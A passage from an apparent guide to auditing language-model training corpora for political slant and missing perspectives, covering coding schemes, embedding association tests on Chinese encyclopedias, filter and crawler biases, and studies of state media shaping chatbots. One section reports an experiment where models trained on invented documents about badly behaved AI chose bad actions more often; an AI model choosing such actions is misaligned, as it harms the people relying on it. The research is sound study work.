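Research on authoritarian attitudes offers a better starting point. Einwiller and colleagues use a measure called right-wing authoritarianism, which has three parts: willingness to see people harmed when a proper authority approves, acceptance of authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. Despite its name, it doesn't measure support for conservative parties. Someone can favour street cameras because of evidence on car theft without holding any of these three attitudes, so an auditor should record deference to authority separately from support for a policy.

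### A small coding scheme

A coding scheme tells labellers what to record about each passage. This one asks for the subject before the stance:

| Value | Record first | Then record the stance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime type | Which feature: competitive elections, participation between elections, equal access to office, service to the public, or rule by one party or leader | Supports, opposes, mixed or none, for each feature | "Elections only reward whoever shouts loudest." Competitive elections: opposes |
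| Civil liberties | Whose liberty, to do what, and who or what limits it | For more protection, for tighter limits, mixed or none | "The march should go ahead, whatever the police fear." Protesters' assembly, limited by police: for more protection |
| Surveillance | Who watches whom, and under what control: a court, another body, none, or not stated | Supports, supports with conditions, opposes, mixed or none | "Cameras are fine if a judge can switch them off." Court control: supports with conditions |

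Labellers should record the writer's own view, not that of anyone quoted. If a reporter quotes a minister praising cameras and adds no opinion, the passage has no stance, though the auditor may want to count such quotations separately. Labellers should also mark whether the passage makes a claim of fact, a value judgement or both, in case the auditor's standard treats them differently. They should tick a separate box if the passage tells people to obey an authority just because it is the authority.

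At least two people with different political views should label the same documents independently. Their agreement is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each labeller marks 85% of documents neutral, 10% supportive and 5% opposed. They would agree on 73.5% of documents by chance (0.85² + 0.10² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.735)/(1 − 0.735), or 0.62, because much of that agreement could be due to chance. In the April version, average kappa across the eight policies was 0.59, ranging from 0.39 on economic policy to 0.81 on migration.

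When kappa is low, the auditor should read the disputed passages and rewrite the scheme before going on. But a high kappa doesn't make it safe to let a model do the labeling. Baumann and colleagues found no relation between how well people agreed on a task and how often models' labels led to wrong conclusions.

If a model applies the scheme, that model could add its own political lean. To limit this, Einwiller and colleagues used three models as judges in part of their test, one Western, one Middle Eastern and one Chinese, and counted an answer as authoritarian only when all three agreed. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more authoritarian answers. Correcting for these errors also adds uncertainty. For one Russian model, the corrected rate of authoritarian answers was 79%, with a confidence interval from 52% to 100%.

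### How an association test works

Association tests need no labelled documents, only word embeddings trained on the corpus and two lists of words, A and B, such as favourable and unfavourable ones. For a target word t, the score is:

s(t, A, B) = average of cos(t, a) over the words a in A − average of cos(t, b) over the words b in B

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A positive score means the target word is closer to list A.

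In an example where each embedding has only two numbers, "democracy" is (0.6, 0.8). List A contains "stability" at (1, 0) and "prosperity" at (0.8, 0.6). List B contains "chaos" at (0, 1) and "decline" at (−0.6, 0.8).

- The cosines with list A are 0.60 and 0.96, which average 0.78.
- The cosines with list B are 0.80 and 0.28, which average 0.54.
- The score is 0.78 − 0.54, or 0.24, so "democracy" leans towards the favourable words.

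Dropping "prosperity" and "decline" from the lists changes the score to 0.60 − 0.80, or −0.20, so "democracy" now leans towards the unfavourable words. With only those two words in the lists, the score is 0.68. These invented embeddings associate "democracy" with both wealth and disorder, so the choice of words determines which association the score reflects, even though the corpus is the same.

### Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

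Yang and Roberts used this test to compare the two encyclopedias, with groups of target words instead of single ones. For most groups, three native speakers chose one representative word before the analysis. A program then found the 50 words nearest to it in each encyclopedia's embeddings, and the speakers removed those that didn't fit. This makes it harder for researchers to pick words that give the result they expect, but it can produce a mixed group. The freedom group includes "freedom of the press" and "civil liberties" alongside "free market", "free price" and "marital autonomy".

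They ran the test with two pairs of lists. One pair follows Communist Party propaganda, with 16 words for stability and prosperity and 16 for turmoil and decline. The other pair is much broader and comes from a general Chinese dictionary of positive and negative expressions. Its negative list includes "financial fluctuation" and "lost livestock".

The difference between the encyclopedias is the average score in Baidu Baike minus the average in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A negative number means that Baidu Baike is less favourable. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To calculate p-values, the researchers randomly reassigned the word embeddings to the two encyclopedias many times and counted how often this gave a difference at least as large in the direction they expected.

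| Target words | Propaganda lists | General lists |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 (p = 0.01) | +0.06 (p = 0.60) |
| Democracy | −0.50 (p = 0.05) | −0.56 (p = 0.03) |
| Elections | −0.27 (p = 0.13) | −0.33 (p = 0.05) |
| Protest | −0.66 (p < 0.01) | −0.09 (p = 0.34) |
| Social control | +0.70 (p = 0.04) | +0.68 (p = 0.01) |
| Surveillance | +0.09 (p = 0.32) | +0.73 (p < 0.01) |

The two pairs of lists give similar results for democracy and social control. For freedom, an auditor using only the propaganda lists would report a clear slant against it in Baidu Baike, while one using only the general lists would report none. For surveillance, only the auditor using the general lists would report a clear slant.

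These results are consistent because the lists measure different things. Baidu Baike may connect freedom with turmoil more than Wikipedia does without writing about it more negatively in general. The surveillance group contains several terms for equipment and control rooms, and the general positive list includes expressions such as "can be used for". Product descriptions, rather than praise for government monitoring, could therefore explain some of the +0.73. An auditor could check this by reading a sample of the sentences that contain these terms.

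Yang and Roberts also compared Wikipedia with embeddings from the *People's Daily*. The result for freedom was −0.29 with the propaganda lists (p = 0.11) and −0.51 with the general lists (p = 0.01). The general lists had shown no difference in Baidu Baike but gave the stronger result here, so neither pair of lists is better for every corpus.

The result also depends on how the embeddings are trained. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) collected more than 500,000 articles from 47 American news outlets and trained embeddings on them in four ways. They then ran a similar test, scored from −2 to 2, where a positive score meant that words for Islam were closer to unpleasant words than words for Christianity were. For the same conservative articles, the four methods gave −0.30, 0.44, 0.52 and 1.18.

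The −0.30 came from Word2Vec, the method Yang and Roberts used for their embeddings. On this news corpus, Word2Vec's similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's judgements of which words are similar, perhaps because the corpus was too small. This is less of a problem for Yang and Roberts, because they used the same method for both encyclopedias and report only the difference between the two. But an auditor with a small corpus should first check the embeddings against human judgements of similarity. Spliethöver and colleagues also point out that different corpora may use different words for the same idea. If one outlet writes "immigrant" where another writes "alien", a list with only one of these words will miss part of the association.

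### Testing the effect on headlines

Yang and Roberts then checked whether the differences between the embeddings would affect a program that used them. They trained programs to label headlines as good or bad news. The programs all learned from the same labelled headlines, drawn from a general collection of about 5,000, and differed only in their embeddings. The test set had about 12,600 Google News headlines, each containing one of the target words.

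Overall accuracy was almost the same with either set of embeddings. A small neural network, the most accurate of the three types of program, scored 82.8% with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. For naive Bayes and a support vector machine, the gap was about half a point.

But two equally accurate programs can make opposite mistakes. If each gets 80 of 100 headlines right, one may have labelled 20 pieces of good news bad, and the other 20 pieces of bad news good. One headline reported that Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The program using Baidu Baike's embeddings labelled it bad news, while people and the program using Wikipedia's embeddings labelled it good. Another headline asked whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture. The Wikipedia program labelled it good news, while people and the Baidu Baike program labelled it bad.

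The main analysis left out neutral headlines, and an appendix included them. In the table, a negative number means the program using Baidu Baike's embeddings rated the headlines more negatively than the one using Wikipedia's. Each cell gives the results for naive Bayes, the support vector machine and the neural network, in that order.

| Headlines about | Good and bad news only | With neutral headlines |
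|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.13, −0.06, −0.04 | −0.11, −0.06, −0.03 |
| Democracy | −0.08, −0.05, −0.04 | −0.08, −0.04, −0.02 |
| Surveillance | −0.01, −0.01, 0.00 | −0.06, −0.05, +0.01 |

Without neutral headlines, the differences on freedom and democracy are statistically significant, except for a borderline one on democracy with the neural network (p = 0.06). None of the differences on surveillance is significant. With neutral headlines, the neural network's differences on freedom and democracy are no longer significant, while the differences on surveillance become significant for the other two types of program. Unexpectedly, Baidu Baike's embeddings lead to more negative ratings of headlines about surveillance, although surveillance words were more favourable in Baidu Baike when measured with the general lists.

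Yang and Roberts had a good reason to prefer the results without neutral headlines, because neutral labels are noisier and including them cut accuracy to between 55% and 62%. The findings on freedom and democracy mostly hold when neutral headlines are included. On surveillance, which encyclopedia looks more favourable depends on the word lists and the labels, so I wouldn't conclude from these results that either one is.

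### Fixing the choices beforehand

An auditor with two pairs of word lists, three types of program and two sets of labels can produce eight results for each value, two from the lists and six from the programs. If there were no real difference and the tests were independent, there would be a 34% chance (1 − 0.95^8) that at least one result would pass the usual 5% threshold. Someone who wants to find a slant can report that result and omit the others.

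It is even easier to get a false result when language models label the text. By choosing among 18 models and a few rewordings of the prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. They could also reverse the direction of a real effect in 68% of cases. They recommend registering the model and prompt before the analysis and reporting every combination tried.

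The written plan for a corpus audit should name the reference, the sample size, the coding scheme, the classifier and its exact prompt, the embedding method and at least two pairs of word lists, one broad and one specific to the dispute. It should also specify which result will decide whether the corpus passes. If the results disagree, the auditor publishes them all and makes the narrower claim they support. For Yang and Roberts' lists, the claim would be that Baidu Baike associates freedom with turmoil and decline more than Chinese Wikipedia does, but not with negative words in general.

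## Finding perspectives that were left out

Yang and Roberts's association tests gave conflicting results for people whom the Chinese Communist Party denounces, such as the Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo and the Dalai Lama. With the propaganda lists, these names were much closer to unfavourable words in Baidu Baike than in Chinese Wikipedia (−0.91, p < 0.01). With the general lists, the difference was reversed (+0.50). Taken at face value, the second result would mean that Baidu Baike, which is under state control, portrays these people more favourably than Chinese Wikipedia does.

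Yang and Roberts thought the more likely explanation was that Baidu Baike says very little about the denounced figures. They used Google to count the pages in each encyclopedia that linked to each of 18 such figures. Chinese Wikipedia had more of these pages for two-thirds of them, although Baidu Baike was sixteen times larger. Because of that difference in size, the raw counts understate the gap. If 20 of Wikipedia's roughly one million entries link to an activist, the same rate in Baidu Baike's 16 million would give 320 links. If Baidu Baike had only 30, it would have more links than Wikipedia but less than a tenth of the expected number.

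A rare name gives the training program few sentences to learn from, so its embedding depends heavily on chance and may end up no closer to words of praise than to words of blame. A name that never appears has no embedding at all. Yang and Roberts could compare only words that occurred in both sets of embeddings, so they dropped six target words.

The denounced group also mixes Communist leaders whom the party later condemned, including Lin Biao and Jiang Qing, with living critics of the government. An average over the group may combine people whom Baidu Baike criticises at length with people it hardly mentions. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate the number of undiscovered species, and *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types."

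### How text goes missing

Censorship is the most obvious cause. Besides the missing entries on 1989, Baidu Baike had no page for Democracy Wall, where people in Beijing put up political posters in the late 1970s, or for the activist Chen Guangcheng. Self-censorship is harder to document, because an editor who decides not to write an article leaves no deleted draft.

Chinese censorship also affects corpora built outside China. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many corpora start from, for 326 sites known to follow Chinese censorship rules. They found text from 325 of them.

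Other text is missing because its publishers keep AI companies out. A website can post a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, what they may read. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for politics and accuracy. Of the neutral outlets, 58% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of the left-leaning ones and 4.1% of the right-leaning ones. The crawler was also blocked by 55.4% of the outlets with high ratings for accuracy and 3.7% of those with low ratings.

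If a builder starts with 100 articles from each political group and loses articles at these rates, 42 neutral, 80 left-leaning and 96 right-leaning articles remain. Comparing only the left and right would show a modest tilt to the right but not the much larger loss of neutral articles.

It is less clear how far blocking has already changed real corpora. In FineWeb, a large public corpus of English web text, the share of text from highly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the rise. Their discussion also gives increases of 54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones after 2023, which are hard to reconcile with those figures. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) points out that robots.txt files show what site owners ask of crawlers, not what a company trained on. Licences can also leave two companies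 that both obey the files with different gaps in their data. The *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, for example, admitted OpenAI's crawlers while excluding others.

Builders then throw away much of what their crawlers collect. An early and well-studied case is C4, a corpus whose makers deleted every page containing a word on a "bad" words list, which was first compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used a program to guess each document's dialect and found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A complaint about the police was therefore more likely to be deleted if it was written in African American English, whatever its argument.

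The "quality" filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from ordinary web pages, and it favoured pages that resembled the approved sources. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest, and together the measured factors explained only about 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

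The filter scored opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election about 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, so a filter like this doesn't necessarily remove politics. But the words "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. Someone describing what it was like to be followed by the police will probably write "I", while the ministry defending the operation probably won't. A high score also didn't indicate accuracy, since news from unreliable outlets scored about as well as news from reliable ones.

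Newer filters still select partly for style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests the model that selects educational text for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. Reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia articles reversed the model's decision for about 7% of them and let in text it would otherwise have rejected.

Quality filters can also remove far more than word lists do. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people that were lost. The two quality filters removed 11% to 45% of the mentions, depending on the filter and the group of people. The two word lists removed at most 4.2%, and the three classifiers for toxic language removed less than 1%.

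Some perspectives have little text to begin with. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) looked at 141 widely spoken languages that barely appear in catalogues of language datasets. A search of research papers found 609 datasets covering only 53 of the languages, and did not confirm any for the other 88. Datasets aren't the same as web pages, but a builder who wants political argument in one of those languages will probably have trouble finding it.

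### Checking a list from outside the corpus

The simplest test for omissions is to list what ought to be there and look for it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, did this in *Who's the Boss?* (2013), using a program to look up 5,143 keywords in the encyclopedias Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Hudong. The keywords came from five lists, including pages that Wikipedia had locked against editing, its most popular articles, and terms that the social media site Weibo had blocked from searches.

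Baidu Baike returned a suitable article for 3,600 of the keywords and Hudong for 3,539, or about 70% each. Censorship doesn't account for all of the other 30%. The program probably failed to match some articles' titles, and Wikipedia's many readers in Taiwan may have cared about subjects that interested few people on the mainland. Citizen Lab also stressed that a government, a company or the site's own users could be responsible for a gap.

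Article length can also point to omissions that checking whether an article exists would miss. Baidu Baike's articles were usually longer than Wikipedia's, with a median of 9,029 characters compared with 4,207. But its article on the dissident artist Ai Weiwei had about 2,000 characters, while Wikipedia's had over 20,000.

Occasionally a site shows why a perspective is missing. Hudong showed some users a message saying they were not allowed to edit "sensitive entries". Baidu Baike let users debate whether England had the first bourgeois revolution, but its discussion page for Xi Jinping returned an error.

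A checklist should include ordinary subjects alongside the sensitive ones. For example, it might list 40 politically sensitive events and 40 everyday ones of similar prominence, such as floods and football finals. If the corpus covers 38 of the everyday events, poor matching and ordinary neglect account for a loss of about 5%. If it covers only 22 of the sensitive events, the same rate of loss would explain about two of the 18 missing ones, and the other 16 need another explanation.

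The sources of the list matter even more. Four of Citizen Lab's five lists were based on Wikipedia, so the study was unlikely to find subjects that Wikipedia also lacked. An auditor could borrow two sources from Ahmed and colleagues: a collection of keywords that had triggered censorship on Chinese platforms, and a US congressional commission's database of people whom China had imprisoned for political reasons. These would help an auditor find subjects that China censors, but an English corpus may instead lack the best arguments for one-party rule. To find those, an auditor would have to consult scholars and officials from one-party states.

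Arguments are harder to search for than names. "Cameras discourage people from joining marches" and "nobody protests when the police are filming" make the same point with few words in common, so a keyword search will miss some versions. A language model or human readers have to read passages on the subject and match them to the list. They should also record who is speaking. If an argument appears only where an opponent quotes it to reject it, the perspective of people who hold it is still missing from the corpus.

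### Reading what the filters threw away

A dataset builder who keeps the discarded text can examine some omissions directly. C4's makers released versions with and without the blocklist filter, which removed documents containing rude words, so Dodge and colleagues could sample 100,000 of the removed documents. A program sorted them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law and politics, and the removed text included legislative debates on same-sex marriage. An auditor with only the filtered version could have found that such debates were scarce, but not that the blocklist was part of the cause.

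For contested values, the auditor should apply the stance labels from the coding scheme to the discards as well as to the corpus. An invented filter for documents about police cameras shows why:

| Documents | Before the filter | After the filter | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For cameras | 630 | 600 | 5% |
| Against cameras | 450 | 300 | 33% |
| Both sides | 120 | 100 | 17% |

The collected text had 1.4 times as many documents for cameras as against, but the final corpus has twice as many. This change can't be seen from the final corpus alone. Removing the 150 documents that the filter took out may still have been right, since they could be copies of one petition, so someone has to read a sample of them to find out.

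For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students review how four filters treated 500 sentences from Common Crawl. The students weighed the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. That figure isn't the error rate of filters in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and two students can't represent everyone with a stake in the answer. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the judgements, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46.

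Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a filter using a list of sexual words caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A filter using a list of slurs caught slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people. The choice of filter therefore affects which groups' mentions are removed, so an auditor who tests one filter can't assume that another behaves the same way.

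In the same study, Stranisci and colleagues also tested three "guardrails", models that normally check a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. Alibaba's guardrail, Qwen3Guard, flagged some sentences as unsafe or controversial even though they had passed all four filters, and 22.8% of those flags were for "politically sensitive" content. Using it in place of word lists to clean a corpus could therefore remove political arguments in the name of safety.

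Outsiders can seldom carry out this test. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released what others would need to reproduce their filters. An auditor can rebuild a filter from its published description, as Gururangan and colleagues did, but the copy may differ from the original. The test also misses articles that the crawler never collected, because they never reached the filter.

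### Using a classifier for censored text

A classifier can help an auditor who has a corpus but no record of how it was produced. Ahmed and colleagues trained one, called CensorshipDetector, using 587,819 Baidu Baike articles as examples of censored text and Chinese Wikipedia as examples of uncensored text. It scores each new passage from 0 (uncensored) to 1 (censored).

The classifier was 99.98% accurate on encyclopedia articles it had not seen before. This is suspiciously high, because many of those articles must have been on uncontroversial subjects such as chemistry or football. The classifier had probably learned to recognise the two encyclopedias' house styles as well as any political differences.

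In a more demanding test, on news, the classifier labelled 2,803 of 3,007 articles from Chinese state media as censored (93%) and 1,769 of 2,032 articles from the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* as uncensored (87%). Overall it was right 91% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues took this as evidence that it detects censorship and not just cultural differences between the encyclopedias. It is some evidence, since the classifier had not trained on news. But state media and an American newspaper also differ in subjects, readers and phrasing, so a classifier could separate them fairly well without detecting censorship.

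As a check, Ahmed and colleagues asked seven chatbots about 491 ordinary nouns with no political meaning, in the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional ones of Taiwan and Hong Kong. If only censorship affected the classifier, its results for these answers should not have depended on the script. They depended on it for two of the seven models, and for four when the researchers wrote the request in English and asked for an answer in one script or the other.

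If the classifier flags 30% of a corpus's Chinese documents in an audit, correcting for its errors puts the true share at (30 − 13)/(93 − 13), or about 21%, provided that the error rates from news apply. Even if correct, that figure would measure only how much of the text resembles text from a censored source, and would not show which events or arguments are missing. The classifier is most useful for choosing which websites or subjects to check first with a list. If a corpus includes web addresses, looking for known state-controlled sites is simpler and easier for others to verify.

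### Estimating what no list contains

A checklist can't reveal an argument that its makers didn't think of. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and they use a method called capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 40% of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about 40% of all the fish in the lake. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that people have also used this method to estimate the number of faults in software and of academic articles on a topic.

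To use it for perspectives, two teams who don't consult each other could each list the arguments about police cameras that they find outside the corpus. One might read court cases and the other might interview residents. With n₁ arguments on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the lists have 40 and 30 arguments and share 20. The first list contains two-thirds of the second, so it presumably contains two-thirds of all the arguments. That makes the total 60, the same as the formula gives (40 × 30 / 20). Together the lists contain 50 different arguments (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing from both. With lists this short, the usual margin of error puts the total between about 50 and 70, so the number missing could be anywhere from none to 20.

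The auditor then checks how many of the 50 known arguments the corpus contains. If it has 35, 15 known arguments are missing, and perhaps 10 more exist that nobody has checked for. The auditor can't use this method to identify those 10, only to decide whether to keep looking.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an argument no more likely to be on the other, which will often be false. Suppose both teams read only newspapers, and newspapers leave out 30 arguments that people who have been under surveillance would make. The lists could still have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 60 arguments, with 10 missing from both lists, when the true total is 90, with 40 missing.

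Even when the teams work separately, the estimated total can be too low, because some arguments are better known than others. Suppose there are 50 famous arguments and 50 obscure ones, and each team finds 80% of the famous ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 40 + 10 = 50 arguments, and the two lists share 32 famous arguments and 2 obscure ones. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, although there are 100. Together the lists contain 66 different arguments, so the auditor would expect to have missed about 8 but would have missed 34.

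The opposite error happens when the teams specialise. Lists of 40 and 30 arguments, one from the interior ministry and one from its critics, might share only 5, and the estimate would jump to 40 × 30 / 5 = 240. It is better for each team to search for arguments on every side.

The estimate also depends on how strictly readers judge two arguments to be the same. With lists of 40 and 30 arguments, a strict reader who finds 15 matches would estimate 80 arguments in total, while a lenient reader who finds 24 would estimate 50. At least two people should match the lists separately, and the auditor should publish the range of estimates.

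An auditor can also get some evidence of missing arguments from a single list by counting how often each argument occurs. If 12 of 300 opposing documents each make a main argument that no other document makes, a standard estimate of the chance that the next document makes a new one is about 12 in 300, or 4%. But this applies only to more documents from the same source. All 300 passed the same censors and filters, so the estimate does not cover arguments that those censors and filters would always block.

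Capture–recapture also requires both samples to come from the world and not from the collection under audit, as *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) explains. That survey covers the closest existing work, which estimates how many entries are missing from databases of facts. Researchers adapted the idea to Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, and their estimates settled on the true number for five of the eight kinds of entry they tested. That result is not very reassuring, because items such as cities or mountains have much clearer boundaries than arguments. Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of the perspectives missing from a training corpus. An auditor who tries it should treat the result as a probable minimum, unless the two lists focus on different sides.

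### What nobody wrote down

All four tests depend on someone having recorded the perspective somewhere. The checklist needs a source, the filter audit needs a discarded document, the classifier needs text to score, and capture–recapture needs an argument that could have reached one of the lists. People who were afraid to write, could not write or saw no point in writing may have left nothing for these tests to find. Older archives don't solve this; Gururangan and colleagues cite historical research showing that archives preserved the accounts of colonial rulers over those of the people they ruled.

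Interviews can recover some of what people were afraid to publish. An auditor of the camera corpus could ask people whom the police have watched what they would have published if it had been safe, and add their arguments to the checklist. The people who agree to talk may be the least frightened, though. Interviews also can't recover the views of people who died without leaving a record.

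## Testing whether the text changed the model

A slant or gap in a corpus matters mainly because a model may learn from it, so an auditor who has measured slants and gaps still has to test whether the model learned from them. Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between stances in corpora and stances in models, but this doesn't establish that the models learned their stances from the corpora. A developer usually chooses both the corpus and the post-training examples, so its preferences could explain the match.

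Suppose 70% of the documents in a corpus support police cameras, and a model trained on it supports cameras in 70% of its answers. If the developer also hired raters who preferred pro-camera answers, the model might have answered the same way after training on a corpus with 40% support. To find out, someone has to train the same model on the 40% corpus, change nothing else, and ask the same questions.

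### Changing the text and nothing else

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a good example of this experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, though on a different subject, the behaviour of AI systems. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other. The researchers then gave each version thousands of situations and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action for an AI assistant.

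| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by invented documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then went through identical post-training. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on text about well-behaved AI. The pre-training text still mattered after post-training, though less than before. But the version trained on text about badly behaved AI, which had done worse than the ordinary one before post-training, now did better, so testing only the pre-trained versions would have led to the wrong prediction.

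Just 1% of the text had a strikingly large effect, but that 1% was unusually well targeted. Tice and colleagues generated thousands of documents for each situation in the first column, and no ordinary corpus covers a political question so thoroughly. Each run also took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip made for training AI.

### Finding scripted news in a corpus and in a model

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) tests whether governments that control the press also influence chatbots through their training text. Training many models from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers combined six smaller studies. Five are about China, where they could identify a large amount of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. They had 530,694 newspaper articles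 that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

In the first study, the researchers searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus with about 189 million Chinese documents. They compared documents by their five-word sequences. If one document has 500 different sequences, another has 200, and they share 80, the similarity is 80/√(500 × 200), or about 0.25. The researchers counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants who read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

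About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The share was higher among documents that named particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%, while documents about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so an auditor who removed documents from those sites would leave most of the copied text in place.

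Waight and colleagues also report that these matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That comparison is lopsided because it includes state text copied to any site, but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia itself. When they searched for copied text from both sources, which is fairer, the ratio was 12 to 1.

The second study used a memorisation probe, a way to test whether particular text was in a model's training data when that data is secret. Models can complete some sentences that appeared many times in their training data. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and compared the completions with the real endings. They measured the difference by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by length. They counted a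 phrase as memorised if the result was below 0.4, which allows up to seven changes in a 20-character ending.

Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the others, so the models probably completed them because they had seen the text, not by luck. This test doesn't measure how much of the text the models saw or whether it changed their answers. A low rate wouldn't prove that the text was absent either, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

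### Adding scripted news to a model

For the third study, the researchers ran an experiment on Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They gave three copies of the 13-billion-parameter version different Chinese text:

- scripted news articles
- unscripted articles from newspapers that are also under state control, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- random web pages from CulturaX without state-coordinated text, matched by length

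The unscripted news helps separate the effect of the scripts from that of Chinese news in general, and the web pages help separate it from the effect of training on more Chinese text. The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), saving a version after every 6,400. They then briefly trained every saved version on the same mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions, and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 without the added Chinese text.

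After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the result. Unscripted news and web pages also made the answers more favourable, though by less. The effect of the scripts is therefore the difference between copies of the model trained on each kind of text, not the whole rise from 50%. If web pages alone had produced 60%, for example, Chinese text in general could account for 10 of the roughly 30 points.

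A count of which answer was more favourable doesn't show how different the answers were. For the question "Is China an autocracy?", they were very different:

| Added text | Answer after the full course of training, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country whose socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |
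| Unscripted news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |

The scripted news changed the meaning of "democracy" as well as the verdict, because the model had adopted the government's definition.

The answers were less clear-cut when the question was whether Chinese local elections are fair. The models trained on scripted news and on web pages both answered yes, and the web-page model added, wrongly, that China has a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted state-controlled news gave the most critical answer, which mentioned that candidates need government approval. The evidence is the pattern across all 144 questions, and single answers like these are only illustrations.

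That pattern held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1. It was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages with a similar writing system, such as Japanese, but it appeared in English too.

### Asking in two languages

If scripted news mostly affects answers in Chinese, a commercial model that learned from it should give answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each answer into the other language, so that raters couldn't tell which language it was originally in. Nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China, and 52.8% of the time when it wasn't. The second figure is close to 50% partly because it averages questions that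 leaned clearly one way with questions that leaned clearly the other.

With a language model as judge, the figure for China rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The fifth study used questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and the answers leaned the same way.

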